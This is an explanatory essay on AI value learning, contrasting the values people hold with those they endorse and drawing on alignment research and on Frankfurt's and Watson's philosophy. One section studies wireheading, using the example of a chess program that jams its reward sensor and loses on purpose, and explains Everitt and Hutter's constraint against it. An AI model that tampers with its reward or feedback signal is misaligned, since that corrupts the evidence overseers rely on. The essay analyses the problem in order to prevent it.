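# Held values and endorsed values in value learning

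## Rewards, values and endorsements

A feeling can strongly influence what someone does whether or not they want to have it. A person with a toothache dislikes the pain and is content to dislike it, while a smoker three days into quitting craves a cigarette and wishes they didn't.

Philosophers have long written about people who want something and wish they didn't. This has also become a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want, because some researchers in the field hope to build systems that infer a person's values and act on them. If such a system observed a smoker who wished they didn't crave cigarettes, it would find plenty of evidence for both the craving and the wish. It could record both as things the smoker values, or it could keep the smoker's approval and disapproval separate from the things they approve and disapprove of. The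 second option makes the model more complicated, so it needs a reason.

### The basic terms

A *reward signal* is a momentary signal, in a brain or a machine, that something is good or bad, and the brain or machine learns from it. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training software by trial and error, the signal is a number that arrives after an action, and the program adjusts itself to make actions that brought high numbers more likely. Brains seem to have something roughly similar, with sugar producing a positive signal and a dentist's drill a negative one. The signal is different from what a person values, since a patient who values a healthy tooth will book a filling even though nearly every signal during it is bad.

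A *utility function* assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent unsure what its actions will lead to can weight each outcome's number by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total (its *expected utility*). A utility function ranks states of the world, including states that nobody will be around to feel anything about, whereas a reward signal is an event that happens to somebody at a particular time. Parents who buy life insurance, for example, care about an outcome that will occur after their death, so they will never receive a reward signal from it.

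People do not have tidy utility functions, so it helps to distinguish the values they hold from the subset they endorse. A *held value* is a person's disposition to be attracted or repelled by something, whatever they think of that disposition. An *endorsed value* is a held value that the person approves of having or acting on when they consider it. Dislike of toothache and craving for a cigarette are both held values, but only the dislike of toothache is endorsed.

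A *second-order desire* is a desire about which desires to have or to act on. The standard example is the smoker's wish to be free of the craving. A second-order desire can also be for a desire the person doesn't yet have, as when someone bored by opera wishes they loved it. That person has no corresponding endorsed value, because on these definitions people can only endorse values they already hold.

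Writers on value learning use the word "value" for different things. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that people value things in several ways, since they have desires and preferences of various kinds and, if they learn by reinforcement, reward functions as well. A reward function is the rule that determines which reward signal a situation produces. Reinforcement learning also has a technical sense of "value", roughly the reward that an agent can expect from now on. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, considers two parts of reinforcement learning theory that might be identified with a person's values, the expected payoff of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes, and argues that identifying values with either one is incomplete.

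### What a value learner has to learn

*Value learning* means building an AI that infers what people value from evidence and acts on that inference, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The usual argument for it is that fixed goals can go badly wrong, and that a machine might be able to learn a goal that nobody can write down. A December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that a very competent machine, combined with people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly, is enough for catastrophe. The column presents this as a conclusion that follows if one accepts certain premises about superintelligence, including that people could give such a machine any goal at all.

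The LessWrong wiki's entry *Value Learning* (2024) traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey argued against simply training an agent on reward, on the ground that maximising a particular reward can come apart from maximising what people value. His alternative gives the agent a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, which the agent revises as its history of observations h grows. It then scores an action a by averaging over the pool:

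score(a) = Σ P(U | h) × E[U | a, h]

The sum runs over every candidate U in the pool, P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given the history, and E[U | a, h] is the utility that U assigns to the action's likely results.

The formula determines which action to take once the scores and probabilities are given, but it doesn't supply them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a household assistant is considering two accounts of what the smoker values. If the smoker values cigarettes, fetching a pack scores 10 and declining scores 0. If the smoker values being free of the habit, fetching scores −10 and declining scores 5. If the assistant puts 70% on the first account, it fetches the pack, because fetching has an expected score of 7 − 3 = 4 and declining has 1.5. At 40%, it declines, because fetching has an expected score of 4 − 6 = −2 and declining has 3. The assistant's choice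 changes at 60%, where the two expected scores are equal.

The result therefore depends on what changes that probability, and by how much. Seeing the smoker buy a pack every morning presumably raises it, and hearing them say "I wish I'd never started" presumably lowers it. The formula doesn't specify how to weigh the purchase against the remark. That depends on what the designer thinks a value is, and how they think someone who has one comes to make such purchases and remarks.

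Neither candidate in the example describes the smoker, who craves cigarettes and disapproves of the craving, and no amount of evidence will fix that. A designer could add a candidate that gives points for cigarettes and takes points away for being someone who craves them. Approval and craving would then be terms in one sum, and much of the disagreement is about whether that loses anything important.

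A value learner needs a theory of what it is learning. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala states that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and that this hampers the design of value learners. He argues that the standard concept of preference is inadequate, and instead proposes mental representations that encode the brain's value function (in the reinforcement-learning sense).

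More computing power would not remove the difficulty either. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, distinguishes between *defining* the behaviour we would want from an AI and computing it. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) addresses only the definition, and allows impractical schemes that use infinite computing power or put any number of questions to a human. Even with these resources, a designer has to say what the answers are evidence of. DeepMind (2020) reached a similar conclusion from a practical starting point. An agent that learns its reward from human behaviour or feedback does not need the reward specified in advance, but someone still has to choose which behaviour or feedback to train on and justify that choice.

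The need has remained as the field's interests have changed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes to jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value, from each individual's idea of a good life to shared ideals. This is a much wider aim than fitting one AI to one person, but it depends as much on the phrase "what people value" as Dewey's did.

### Stated preferences, revealed preferences and pleasure

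Three measures often come up as possible alternatives to the theory. A person's *stated preferences* are what they say they want. Their *revealed preferences* are what an observer infers from their choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer. Their *momentary pleasure* is how good or bad an experience feels while it is happening.

For a person with a toothache, it hardly matters whether we measure values by words, choices or feelings. They say they want the pain to stop, take a painkiller, and feel better when it works. A smoker on a bad day says they want to quit, buys a pack on the way home, and feels a rush of relief at the first drag. The smoker's choice and feeling both conflict with their words. Choices and feelings can also conflict with each other, as when a hunger striker keeps choosing something that feels dreadful.

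A theorist could stipulate that one of the three is, by definition, the person's values, and economists have often found it convenient to work with choices alone. But defining values as choices conflicts with ordinary speech. People say "I don't always act in accordance with my values", and others take this as an admission that might be true or false. If values were whatever a person's choices revealed, the sentence would contradict itself. Defining values as pleasure has a similar problem, because someone can enjoy a drug's rush enormously and still deny, without confusion, that the rush is among the things they value.

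Stated preferences can misrepresent a person's values, even though they seem the safest candidate because they let the person speak for themselves. People take back what they said about their own values, and often describe the old statement as a mistake. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) collect examples in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. One speaker thought they wanted something until they tried it, another pursued something for years and now attributes that to a social script, and a third is embarrassed by what they considered life's highest purpose in their teens. If the earlier statements had settled what the speakers valued, the speakers could not have been mistaken. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a person's values are none of the three measures. They take values to be a high-level structure inside the mind, and statements and choices to be useful proxies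 that fail in some cases, even in everyday life.

This argument rests on what people say about themselves, and so on stated preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in a footnote. It shows that people *talk* as if their values were something beyond their words, choices and pleasures. That is decent evidence that the word "values" doesn't mean any of these three measures, but weaker evidence that it refers to some single further thing.

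The same caution applies to held and endorsed values, which are easy to confuse with two of the measures. People can say they approve of something without endorsing it. A smoker may tell the doctor that they long to quit because they think patients are supposed to say so, but on honest reflection not mind smoking at all. A held value also may not show up in anyone's choices. A smoker who gets through the third day without buying a pack still has the craving, but an observer who saw only their shopping receipts wouldn't know about it.

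### How the question arose

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong dropped the assumption that a person's values are complete and consistent, and set out to extract one consistent reward function from the contradictory evidence that a single human provides. His formal scheme gave each value a weight and a separate endorsement, which could be negative. A reader soon asked what the separate endorsement was for, given that people dislike pain and also endorse disliking it.

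Armstrong's later research agenda kept the idea of levels. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic response, describes the intended procedure. The AI collects simple comparisons (this is better than that), each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. It sorts them by level, with preferences about preferences above preferences about things, and combines them from the top down. It updates its procedure after each level and ends with a utility function over whole histories of the world.

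John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, and his collaborator David Lorell began their 2024 post on not knowing our own values with two puzzles. The first is how people can learn about their values at all, when facts about how the world is do not settle how it should be. The second is what the brain's reward signal is for, if it isn't itself a person's values. They proposed that each puzzle solves the other, because reward is evidence about values. Their follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), discusses what it could mean for such values to be real. Neither post gives endorsement a separate variable. In their account, the role of reflection is to improve a person's estimate of what they value.

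Wentworth (2025), in *What is the alignment problem*, then proposed this model as his best account of what "human values" refers to, while granting that it makes an empirical claim about human minds and might be false. He added that when other people define the term, their definition almost never matches how they use it. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, replied that Wentworth's definition had the same defect. He predicted, without reporting a survey, that if someone on the street were asked for ten everyday cases in which their desires differ from their values, the definition would pick out the desire in every case.

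Wentworth answered that desires tend to be short-sighted and values deeper, and that his definition was aimed at whatever lies upstream of the reward signals, often far upstream. Byrnes didn't think time scale was the difference, because a desire such as wanting to be a father one day can last for decades. He thought that when a person values something, the thought of *oneself* pursuing it appeals as well. Wentworth agreed that such self-reflective reasoning is a central part of values, but he expected it to emerge from his model without being built in, as the mind noticed that a thing and the thought of pursuing it brought different rewards. Byrnes still had a practical worry that a course of action can seem appealing under one description and unappealing under another, which leaves it unclear what an AI aligned with the person's values should do.

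This exchange raises two questions. The first is whether a model of what a person values needs to represent endorsement separately, or whether approving of a desire is just another held value, with oneself as its object. The second is what an AI should do if its model does keep endorsement separate. Suppose the smoker asks the assistant to order a pack, and the assistant knows that they crave a cigarette and that they disown the craving. Knowing both facts doesn't settle whether it should place the order, decline, or first remind the smoker of what they said last week.

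## How a learner infers values from reward signals

Dewey's formula scores actions using a probability for each candidate utility function, but it doesn't specify how evidence should change those probabilities. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a rule for one kind of evidence, the reward signal.

Everitt and Hutter were concerned with *wireheading*, in which an agent gets high reward by tampering with the signal instead of doing its task. Suppose a chess program receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A sufficiently capable program could alter its own sensor so that it always reads 1, and a program that only maximised reward would have an incentive to do so. A program with a fixed utility function over board positions would gain nothing from this, because altering the sensor doesn't change the board, but somebody has to write that function.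 Everitt and Hutter wanted the convenience of reward without the incentive to tamper. In their scheme, *value reinforcement learning*, the agent tries to maximise a utility function it doesn't know and treats reward as evidence about that function.

### The update and the constraint

The agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. The state includes the board and the agent's sensors. A judge who has the true utility function looks at the state and issues a reward equal to the state's utility. The agent sees only the reward r that comes through its sensors, and r matches the judge's reward unless the agent has tampered with the sensors.

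The agent starts with two sets of beliefs. B covers what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. C covers what is worth pursuing, and starts from a prior probability C(u) for each candidate utility function u. After observing a reward, the agent updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence:

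C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

The term C(r | s, u) is 1 if u assigns state s the value r, and 0 otherwise. C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the candidates that assign s the value r. The update therefore eliminates every candidate that assigns s a value other than the observed reward, and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1.

To choose an action, the agent computes its expected utility, using the beliefs it would have after seeing the reward:

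V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

The sum runs over every state, reward and candidate. An agent that maximises V(a) still wireheads, because every candidate consistent with a reward of r assigns the state a value of r. The average of u(s) over those candidates is therefore r, and V(a) equals the expected reward.

In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess program can either reach a neutral position or lose. It has two candidate utility functions, which both rate the neutral position at 0. The true one rates losing at −1 and has a prior of 2/3, while the other rates losing at +1 and has a prior of 1/3. The program evaluates a plan to lose on purpose with its reward sensor jammed at 1. Only the second function is consistent with a reward of 1 after a loss, so the plan scores 1 and the neutral position scores 0. The program would therefore lose on purpose and create false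 evidence that losing was right.

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict which actions the agent may consider. An action is allowed only if, for every state it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The left side is the probability of *seeing* reward r in that state, given the condition of the sensors. The right side is the probability that the state is really *worth* r. The designer must make B and C agree whenever the sensors are accurate. With the jammed sensor, the program is certain to see a reward of 1 but assigns a probability of only 1/3 to losing being worth 1, so the rule excludes the plan.

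For allowed actions, the agent can't expect its own choice to push its beliefs about utility in any particular direction. Averaged over the rewards it might see, its updated probability for each candidate equals the prior, C(u). The score then reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

and the reward has dropped out. Losing with an honest sensor scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than 0, so the program avoids losing. It can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

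The rule doesn't require the designer to list the actions that count as tampering, which would be very hard to do for a capable agent. It also allows harmless tampering. Both candidates rate the neutral position at 0, so the rule would allow the program to jam the sensor at 0 there, but the program would gain nothing by it.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent worked out a suitable prior from two states that the designers guaranteed to be honest, and under most settings its allowed actions led only to honest states. The test is modest, and the theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter list longer sequences and approximate agreement between B and C as open problems.

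For human values, the more worrying assumption is that the judge's reward always equals the true utility. That is reasonable for a chess referee, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A parent who praises a child for every hour at the piano may care only about the child's enjoyment of music. In a brain, some reward signals may be wrong from the start, without any tampering, so the learner has to consider what other than the true utility could have produced them.

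### Ant larvae and explaining away

Wentworth and Lorell propose that human brains treat reward as evidence about values, and that people revise beliefs about their own values with the same mechanisms they use for all other beliefs. Their follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, describes Everitt and Hutter's scheme as an idealised version of their model.

For example, a diner tries escamoles, which are edible ant larvae, for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then someone tells the diner that they are ant larvae. The diner pictures the larvae squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers their estimate of how good escamoles are. Someone else says that escamoles are very healthy. Because the diner already believes that they value health, they raise the estimate again without any new reward signal. Later, on reflection, the diner attributes the disgust to an automatic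 aversion to having insects in their mouth and partly reverses the downgrade.

That last step is called *explaining away*. Lorell illustrated it with a pavement that could be wet from rain or from a sprinkler. Someone who sees the wet pavement becomes more confident that it rained, but less confident again if they then learn that the sprinkler was on.

The same reasoning can be worked through for the disgust, with made-up numbers. Suppose the diner feels disgust if they have an inborn aversion to insects, if they really disvalue eating escamoles, or both, and never otherwise. Before the meal, the aversion has a probability of 0.5 and the real disvalue has a probability of 0.2, independently of each other. There is no disgust only when both causes are absent, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the probability of disgust is 0.6. A real disvalue always produces it. Once the diner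 feels disgust, therefore,

P(disvalue | disgust) = (0.2 × 1) / 0.6 ≈ 0.33

The diner then learns that they do have the inborn aversion. The aversion guarantees the disgust by itself, so the diner would have felt it whether or not the disvalue was real:

P(disvalue | disgust, aversion) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

The probability returns to its starting value, so the disgust provides no evidence. Wentworth and Lorell's diner reverses only part of the downgrade, which would make sense if the aversion didn't always cause disgust. If the aversion alone causes disgust 80% of the time, the final probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.24.

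In the original example, the diner describes this step by saying that on reflection they don't endorse their reaction. In the calculation, this means only that the reaction is poor evidence of their values. The statement sounds like a smoker's disapproval of a craving, but the model has variables for the aversion, the disvalue and the disgust, and none for endorsement.

This calculation is enough for someone who is unsure what they value. It may not be enough for a diner who is certain that they disvalue escamoles but wishes they didn't, perhaps because they are marrying into a family that serves the dish every Sunday. The probability that this diner really disvalues escamoles is already 1, so there is nothing left to explain away. The wish could be added as another thing the diner values, but the calculation itself does not represent it, or the scruples of a sadist who enjoys hurting people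 but refuses to do it.

### Values on a television screen

Treating rewards as evidence of a person's values assumes that those values exist. One commenter on the escamoles post asked whether there really was a thing called "human values" that people's desires gradually converge on.

Wentworth answered that the post's claim was about how people reason and could be true even if "real values" didn't exist. He imagined a program built to model its world as the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but connected to a webcam. The program would try to learn the positions of patterns on a grid that doesn't exist.

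Another reader found even the claim about reasoning strange. He argued that someone who tries a food and finds it disappointing has learned something about the food but nothing about their values. If they turn out to like it, he thought, there is no fact about whether they liked it all along.

In the follow-up post, Wentworth and Lorell treat values as slightly more real than the imaginary grid. They describe a television showing a strange object called a squirgle. The video is computer-generated, so there is no squirgle in the world. Even so, a viewer can predict that a shiny spot on the squirgle will still be there later, or discover a scratch they had missed. The squirgle is "a thing" insofar as the idea of a single object makes the pictures easier to summarise and predict. In the analogy, the screen is the brain's stream of reward signals and the squirgle is the person's values. Wentworth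 and Lorell acknowledge that this depends on a fact about brains. If no consistent set of values compactly summarised someone's rewards, a sceptic about that person's values would be right.

Wentworth and Lorell also use the analogy to separate changes in values from changes in beliefs about values. If one squirgle gradually turns into another, the squirgle itself has changed, but if the viewer notices a feathery patch that was also visible in earlier footage, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. They count ageing and pregnancy as changes in values because both alter a person's rewards over a long period. Their example of a change in beliefs is someone who thought they valued power but finds in practice that they are too squeamish to step on other people, and would have been at any earlier point.

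The values a learner infers depend on how it summarizes the rewards, as a commenter showed with rats. Rats normally find very salty water unpleasant, but they find it rewarding when they are short of salt. An observer could say that their values changed, or that they valued a stable salt level throughout. Wentworth replied that the choice depends on which description compresses the rewards better.

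If half of a television screen suddenly turns solid blue, the viewer will assume that the television has broken, because televisions often break that way and squirgles are not known to cause this. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush similarly. People know that drugs interfere with reward signals, so someone who feels a rush has good reason to attribute it to the drug and leave their estimate of their own values unchanged.

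### Which rewards count as errors

The drug example is persuasive partly because most readers already think that a drug rush is a false signal. Another commenter asked how someone without that belief could decide whether a signal is false. Suppose a person who loves singing falls ill, and singing feels meaningless until they recover. They could say either that the illness disrupted their rewards or that what they value is singing while healthy. Both accounts fit every reward the person has received and would fit any future ones. The commenter argued that, because there is no real squirgle behind the screen, a viewer has no principled basis for calling the blue half a fault rather than part of the picture.

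People disagree about whether they would want a machine that gave them a wonderful but illusory life. Some are horrified by the offer because they care about what actually happens in the world. Others see no problem with it, provided they would never find out.

Wentworth replied that hidden variables are often useful even when no amount of data would determine them exactly. He gave the example of temperature in a simple model of a gas, which treats the particles' velocities as random draws from a bell curve whose width depends on the temperature. An observer who measured every velocity exactly could estimate the temperature very closely but would still be slightly uncertain, with nothing left in the model to measure. Temperature is a useful concept despite that uncertainty. Wentworth suggested that if two people received much the same rewards and disagreed about the machine, the difference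 would lie in their priors, which their physiology would have built in somehow.

This answers the objection that a quantity must be meaningless if data can't settle it. But the gas is an easier case than the escamoles, because observers with different priors will nearly agree once they have measured enough particles. Once the diner knows that the aversion is present and always causes disgust, further disgust provides no information. Diners who started at 0.2 and 0.8 will stay there, however many plates of escamoles they eat. A machine learning their values from their disgust would have the same problem, and its conclusion would depend on the prior its designers chose.

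Byrnes raised a different doubt, about why people call a reward unreliable. Some drug users say the drug is hijacking their reward system, while others say it's great and they want more. He thinks the two groups differ in whether they like the idea of *themselves* pursuing the drug, and that those who dislike the idea describe the urge as an intrusion from outside. He gave the example of someone whose allergy pill makes them more and more tired. At first they blame the pill, but eventually they say they don't care about their work or their resolutions and just want to go to bed, even though neither the pill nor the evidence about what causes the tiredness has changed.

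If Byrnes is right, the diner may disapprove of the disgust first and classify it as a bad signal afterwards. The explaining-away calculation reverses this order, with the diner first working out that the disgust is a bad signal and then declining to endorse it. Wentworth's model may be able to accommodate Byrnes's order, since he expects self-reflective reasoning to emerge from it, but approval would then partly determine which rewards count as evidence.

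### Reward as training

Byrnes also has a rival account of what reward does. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes two learning processes that run side by side in the brain. One learns facts from the senses, and the other adjusts desires according to reward. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates a person's picture of the world without changing what they want, while enjoying a new activity makes them want to do it again. On this account, the enjoyment creates a new desire and isn't evidence of a value the person already had. His *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* derives all desires and values from valence, the immediate sense that a thought is good or bad, and he doubts that a person's desires converge on any fixed set of values as they learn.

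In *Reward is not the optimization target*, alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is better understood as something that shapes an artificial neural network than as a kind of utility function. For example, rewarding a network for picking up litter strengthens whatever computations led it to notice the litter and put it away. Turner has since said he had in mind algorithms that learn without a model of the world, so the argument may not carry over to people, who plan.

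*Evidentialism about Reward* (Paul de Font-Reaulx, 2026) defends the view that reward is evidence. It starts from theorists' expectation that reward is both a simple, inborn signal that the brain can learn from and what a person is ultimately trying to get. If reward is only the inborn signal, then science and love are just roundabout ways of obtaining it, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that triggers it. If reward is the achievement of sophisticated goals, such as proving a theorem, it is hard to explain how people acquire those goals, since learning them would already require something to aim at.

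His solution is to treat the reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, *basic value*, and to say that the person aims at basic value rather than at the signal. He compares this to seeing. Light on the retina helps the brain estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the light. A reward from pressing the button is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it works. Reflection can also change an estimate of basic value directly, as when someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. Basic value needn't correspond to anything in the world. A man might organise his life around holiness, and we could explain his behaviour even if nothing were holy.

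It is surprisingly hard to tell the two accounts apart by their mathematics. A standard learning rule, which de Font-Reaulx uses to illustrate how brains update, compares what an agent expected in state s with what it found on reaching the next state, s′:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = V(s) + δ

If a mouse hears a sound it associates with nothing and then gets cheese worth 1, the prediction error δ is 1, and the sound's value rises from 0 to 1. Byrnes can read this as cheese training the mouse to care about the sound. But de Font-Reaulx points out that, in simple settings, the same kind of rule still converges on the right answer if the reward r is only a noisy clue to basic value, provided that the clue is accurate on average. The rule doesn't converge on the right answer if the signal is systematically misleading. For example, an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal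 tracks sugar will never learn what it basically values from the signal alone.

The two accounts make different predictions when a person knows that a reward signal is false. The person should discount the signal if reward is evidence, but it will change what they want anyway if reward is training. The doughnut example favours the evidence account, but Byrnes gives an example that counts against it. He has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. If reward were only evidence, he could smoke a cigarette, recognise that nicotine produces a false signal, and not become addicted. Defenders of the evidence account can reply that many optical illusions persist after people understand them. However, an illusion doesn't usually get stronger each time someone looks at it, whereas a smoker's craving often grows with the habit. Reward probably works in both ways for people. If so, a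 machine that treated every reward as evidence would mistake some desires created by rewards for values the person already had.

### Values outside the reward signal

Both accounts look for a person's values in rewards or in what the brain learns from them. Aronowitz argues that some values are also present in how people divide up their options. She describes Masha, an atheist raised in a religious Jewish household, who sincerely rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy. Yet when Masha plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she might well eat something else if she instead asked whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her former life.

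The obvious reply is that Masha has a leftover habit, which is a clue only to what she used to value. Aronowitz accepts this kind of reply for some machines. An engineer who designs a robot to escape from hedge mazes can first decide what to reward and then work out the most useful map, so the map adds nothing to what the rewards determine. People's ways of dividing up the world have other sources. In one experiment she cites, participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when somebody changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe movement. She says she knows of no study testing whether values that people have given up survive in this way, so the inference from Masha's lunch to her values rests mostly on philosophical argument.

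Part of that argument concerns Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares only single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating would protect birds far better. If values are only in the rewards, Hamza cares fully about birds and has just reasoned badly about windows. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent, particularly if he did this regularly. She says the same of Masha, who could resolve the conflict either by dropping the old categories or by coming to care about the rules again. In her view, Masha's current disavowal of the rules doesn't by itself determine which she should do.

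## What it is to endorse a value

The approval involved in endorsing a value could be another desire, a judgement, a policy or a feeling about oneself, and a system built to detect it would need different evidence in each case. Philosophers worked on what kind of approval this is for decades before anyone planned to build a value learner, largely to explain how someone such as an addict can act deliberately but not freely.

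### Wanting a desire to win

Frankfurt (1971) argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* that people differ from other animals in caring which of their desires move them to act. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The physician wants to crave the drug, which is a second-order desire, but he doesn't want to take it or approve of taking it, and he might even arrange things so that he can't.

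Someone has a *second-order volition*, a stronger attitude, when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. For example, a man might want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work rather than by his other desires. He must already want to concentrate, because otherwise there would be no such desire to move him. Endorsing a value likewise requires already having it.

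Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who have the same physical addiction and all take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. He struggles against the craving but always gives in. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. He may feel torn and reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be someone who acts on the craving.

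A value learner that followed this account would look for signs of the addicts' attitudes to the craving, such as attempts to weaken it or keep it going. It would also need a way to represent the wanton. Frankfurt thinks calling him neutral is misleading, because it suggests he finds both desires equally acceptable. Suppose a designer gave every held value an endorsement score between −1 and 1. A score of 0 would fit someone who had considered the craving and didn't mind it either way, but the wanton has never considered it, so he should have no score.

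Second-order volitions need not be wise or moral. Frankfurt says that a person may form them capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. This makes it less obvious why they should carry special weight, for the person or for a machine acting on their behalf.

### The regress and the question of authority

Suppose a smoker wants their desire to quit to outweigh their desire to smoke. We can ask whether they also want to have this higher-level desire, and then whether they want to want to have it. If a desire needs approval from a higher-level desire, the higher-level desire seems to need approval too, and the series never ends.

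Frankfurt accepted that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, but said that common sense and "a saving fatigue" usually keep people from continuing it. He also thought that a person could stop at a point that wasn't arbitrary. He wrote that when someone commits decisively to one of their desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. A man who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this doesn't arise.

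Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. The smoker now has a craving, a desire to quit, and a desire that the desire to quit should win. Being about another desire doesn't give the third the authority to settle the conflict, and the smoker might not care whether it prevails. Watson thought the appeal to decisive commitment didn't help. If commitment only means refusing to form a desire of a still higher order, the refusal is arbitrary. If commitment is what gives a desire its authority, higher-order desires are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

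The designer of a value learner faces the same objection. A rule that gives extra weight to second-order desires needs a justification other than the fact that they are second-order.

*Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* raises the further difficulty that an account of what makes a desire a person's own should also apply to beliefs, and one based on higher-level approval doesn't. A man may wish he could stop believing that his business is failing, but the belief is no less his.

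Frankfurt later described the end of the regress as *wholeheartedness*. Somebody who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the total indefinitely, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once they are satisfied that it is right. Similarly, a smoker wholeheartedly wants to quit if they approve of the desire and have no inclination to change that attitude. Their satisfaction is an absence of inner resistance rather than another desire one level up, so it doesn't need approval of its own.

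This deals with the regress better than with Watson's objection. A person may feel no resistance because they are depressed or worn out, and it would be odd if exhaustion gave their wishes more authority. A learner would also struggle to tell contentment from apathy, since neither leads a person to try to change.

### Judging what is worth pursuing

Watson's account begins with a disagreement between Hume and Plato. Hume holds that reason works out how to get what a person wants but does not determine what they want. Plato holds that reason is itself a source of motivation, because someone who judges a thing to be good thereby has some desire for it. Watson agrees with Plato to the extent that he takes *valuing* something to involve judging it good or worth pursuing. He contrasts this with desires such as hunger and anger, which arise regardless of the person's judgment.

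Watson gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. In his view, the player sees no good in doing this, not even a small good that the harm outweighs. Watson draws the same distinction between two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that sex has some value but that celibacy has more, so he regards abstinence as a real loss. The other thinks that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and doesn't believe he is giving anything up.

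Watson admits such complete rejection may be rare. More often, people see some value in a thing but want it more than they think it is worth. He also thinks people can judge their appetites to be good. Most people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules fed them and ended their hunger for good. They judge the appetite worth having as well as worth satisfying, which is very close to endorsing it.

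Watson distinguishes valuing from desiring by where a want comes from, not by what it is for. A person may want to eat because they are hungry or because they think they need the nourishment. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends they would set out, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. He concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have worked out such a conception, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they would defend.

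A learner that used this account would look for people's judgements about what is worth doing, and would have to consider when and why people make them. Watson points out that a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgement. During a craving, a smoker may sincerely say that a cigarette is worth it, although they thought otherwise an hour earlier and will regret the remark tomorrow. People also use the language of values to express mere conditioning. Someone brought up to avoid divorce may feel guilty at the thought of it and say that divorce is wicked, while seeing no justification for staying married. On Watson's account, that person is averse to divorce but doesn't disvalue it.

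Watson can give judgements an authority that higher-order desires lack. A judgement about what is best to do, all things considered, already answers the question a person faces when their desires conflict, whereas a further desire is one more thing to take into account. People can reject some of their judgements only on the basis of others, and someone who rejected all of them at once would have no point of view from which to do it. Watson doesn't claim that the judgements are correct, or that they always form a single consistent outlook.

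Watson also explains second-order volitions. The smoker's reasons for quitting are also reasons for wanting to act on the desire to quit, so the volition follows from the judgement about smoking. Watson thinks that people usually ask what is worth doing before they ask about their own desires. If he is right, the smoker's endorsement is a judgement about smoking, and the second-order volition is useful evidence of it.

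### Desires to desire, and policies

In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1989) held that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this view, valuing is a kind of desire and involves no separate faculty of judgement, so Watson's question about authority applies to it as well.

The account also covers more than endorsement. On this account, someone who is bored by opera but wishes they loved it already values opera, although they don't yet hold the value. Frankfurt's physician is more of a problem, since he desires to desire the drug and plainly doesn't value it. A natural repair would be to count only the desires that a person wants to have for their own sake. The physician wants the craving only to understand his patients, so on the revised account he doesn't value the drug.

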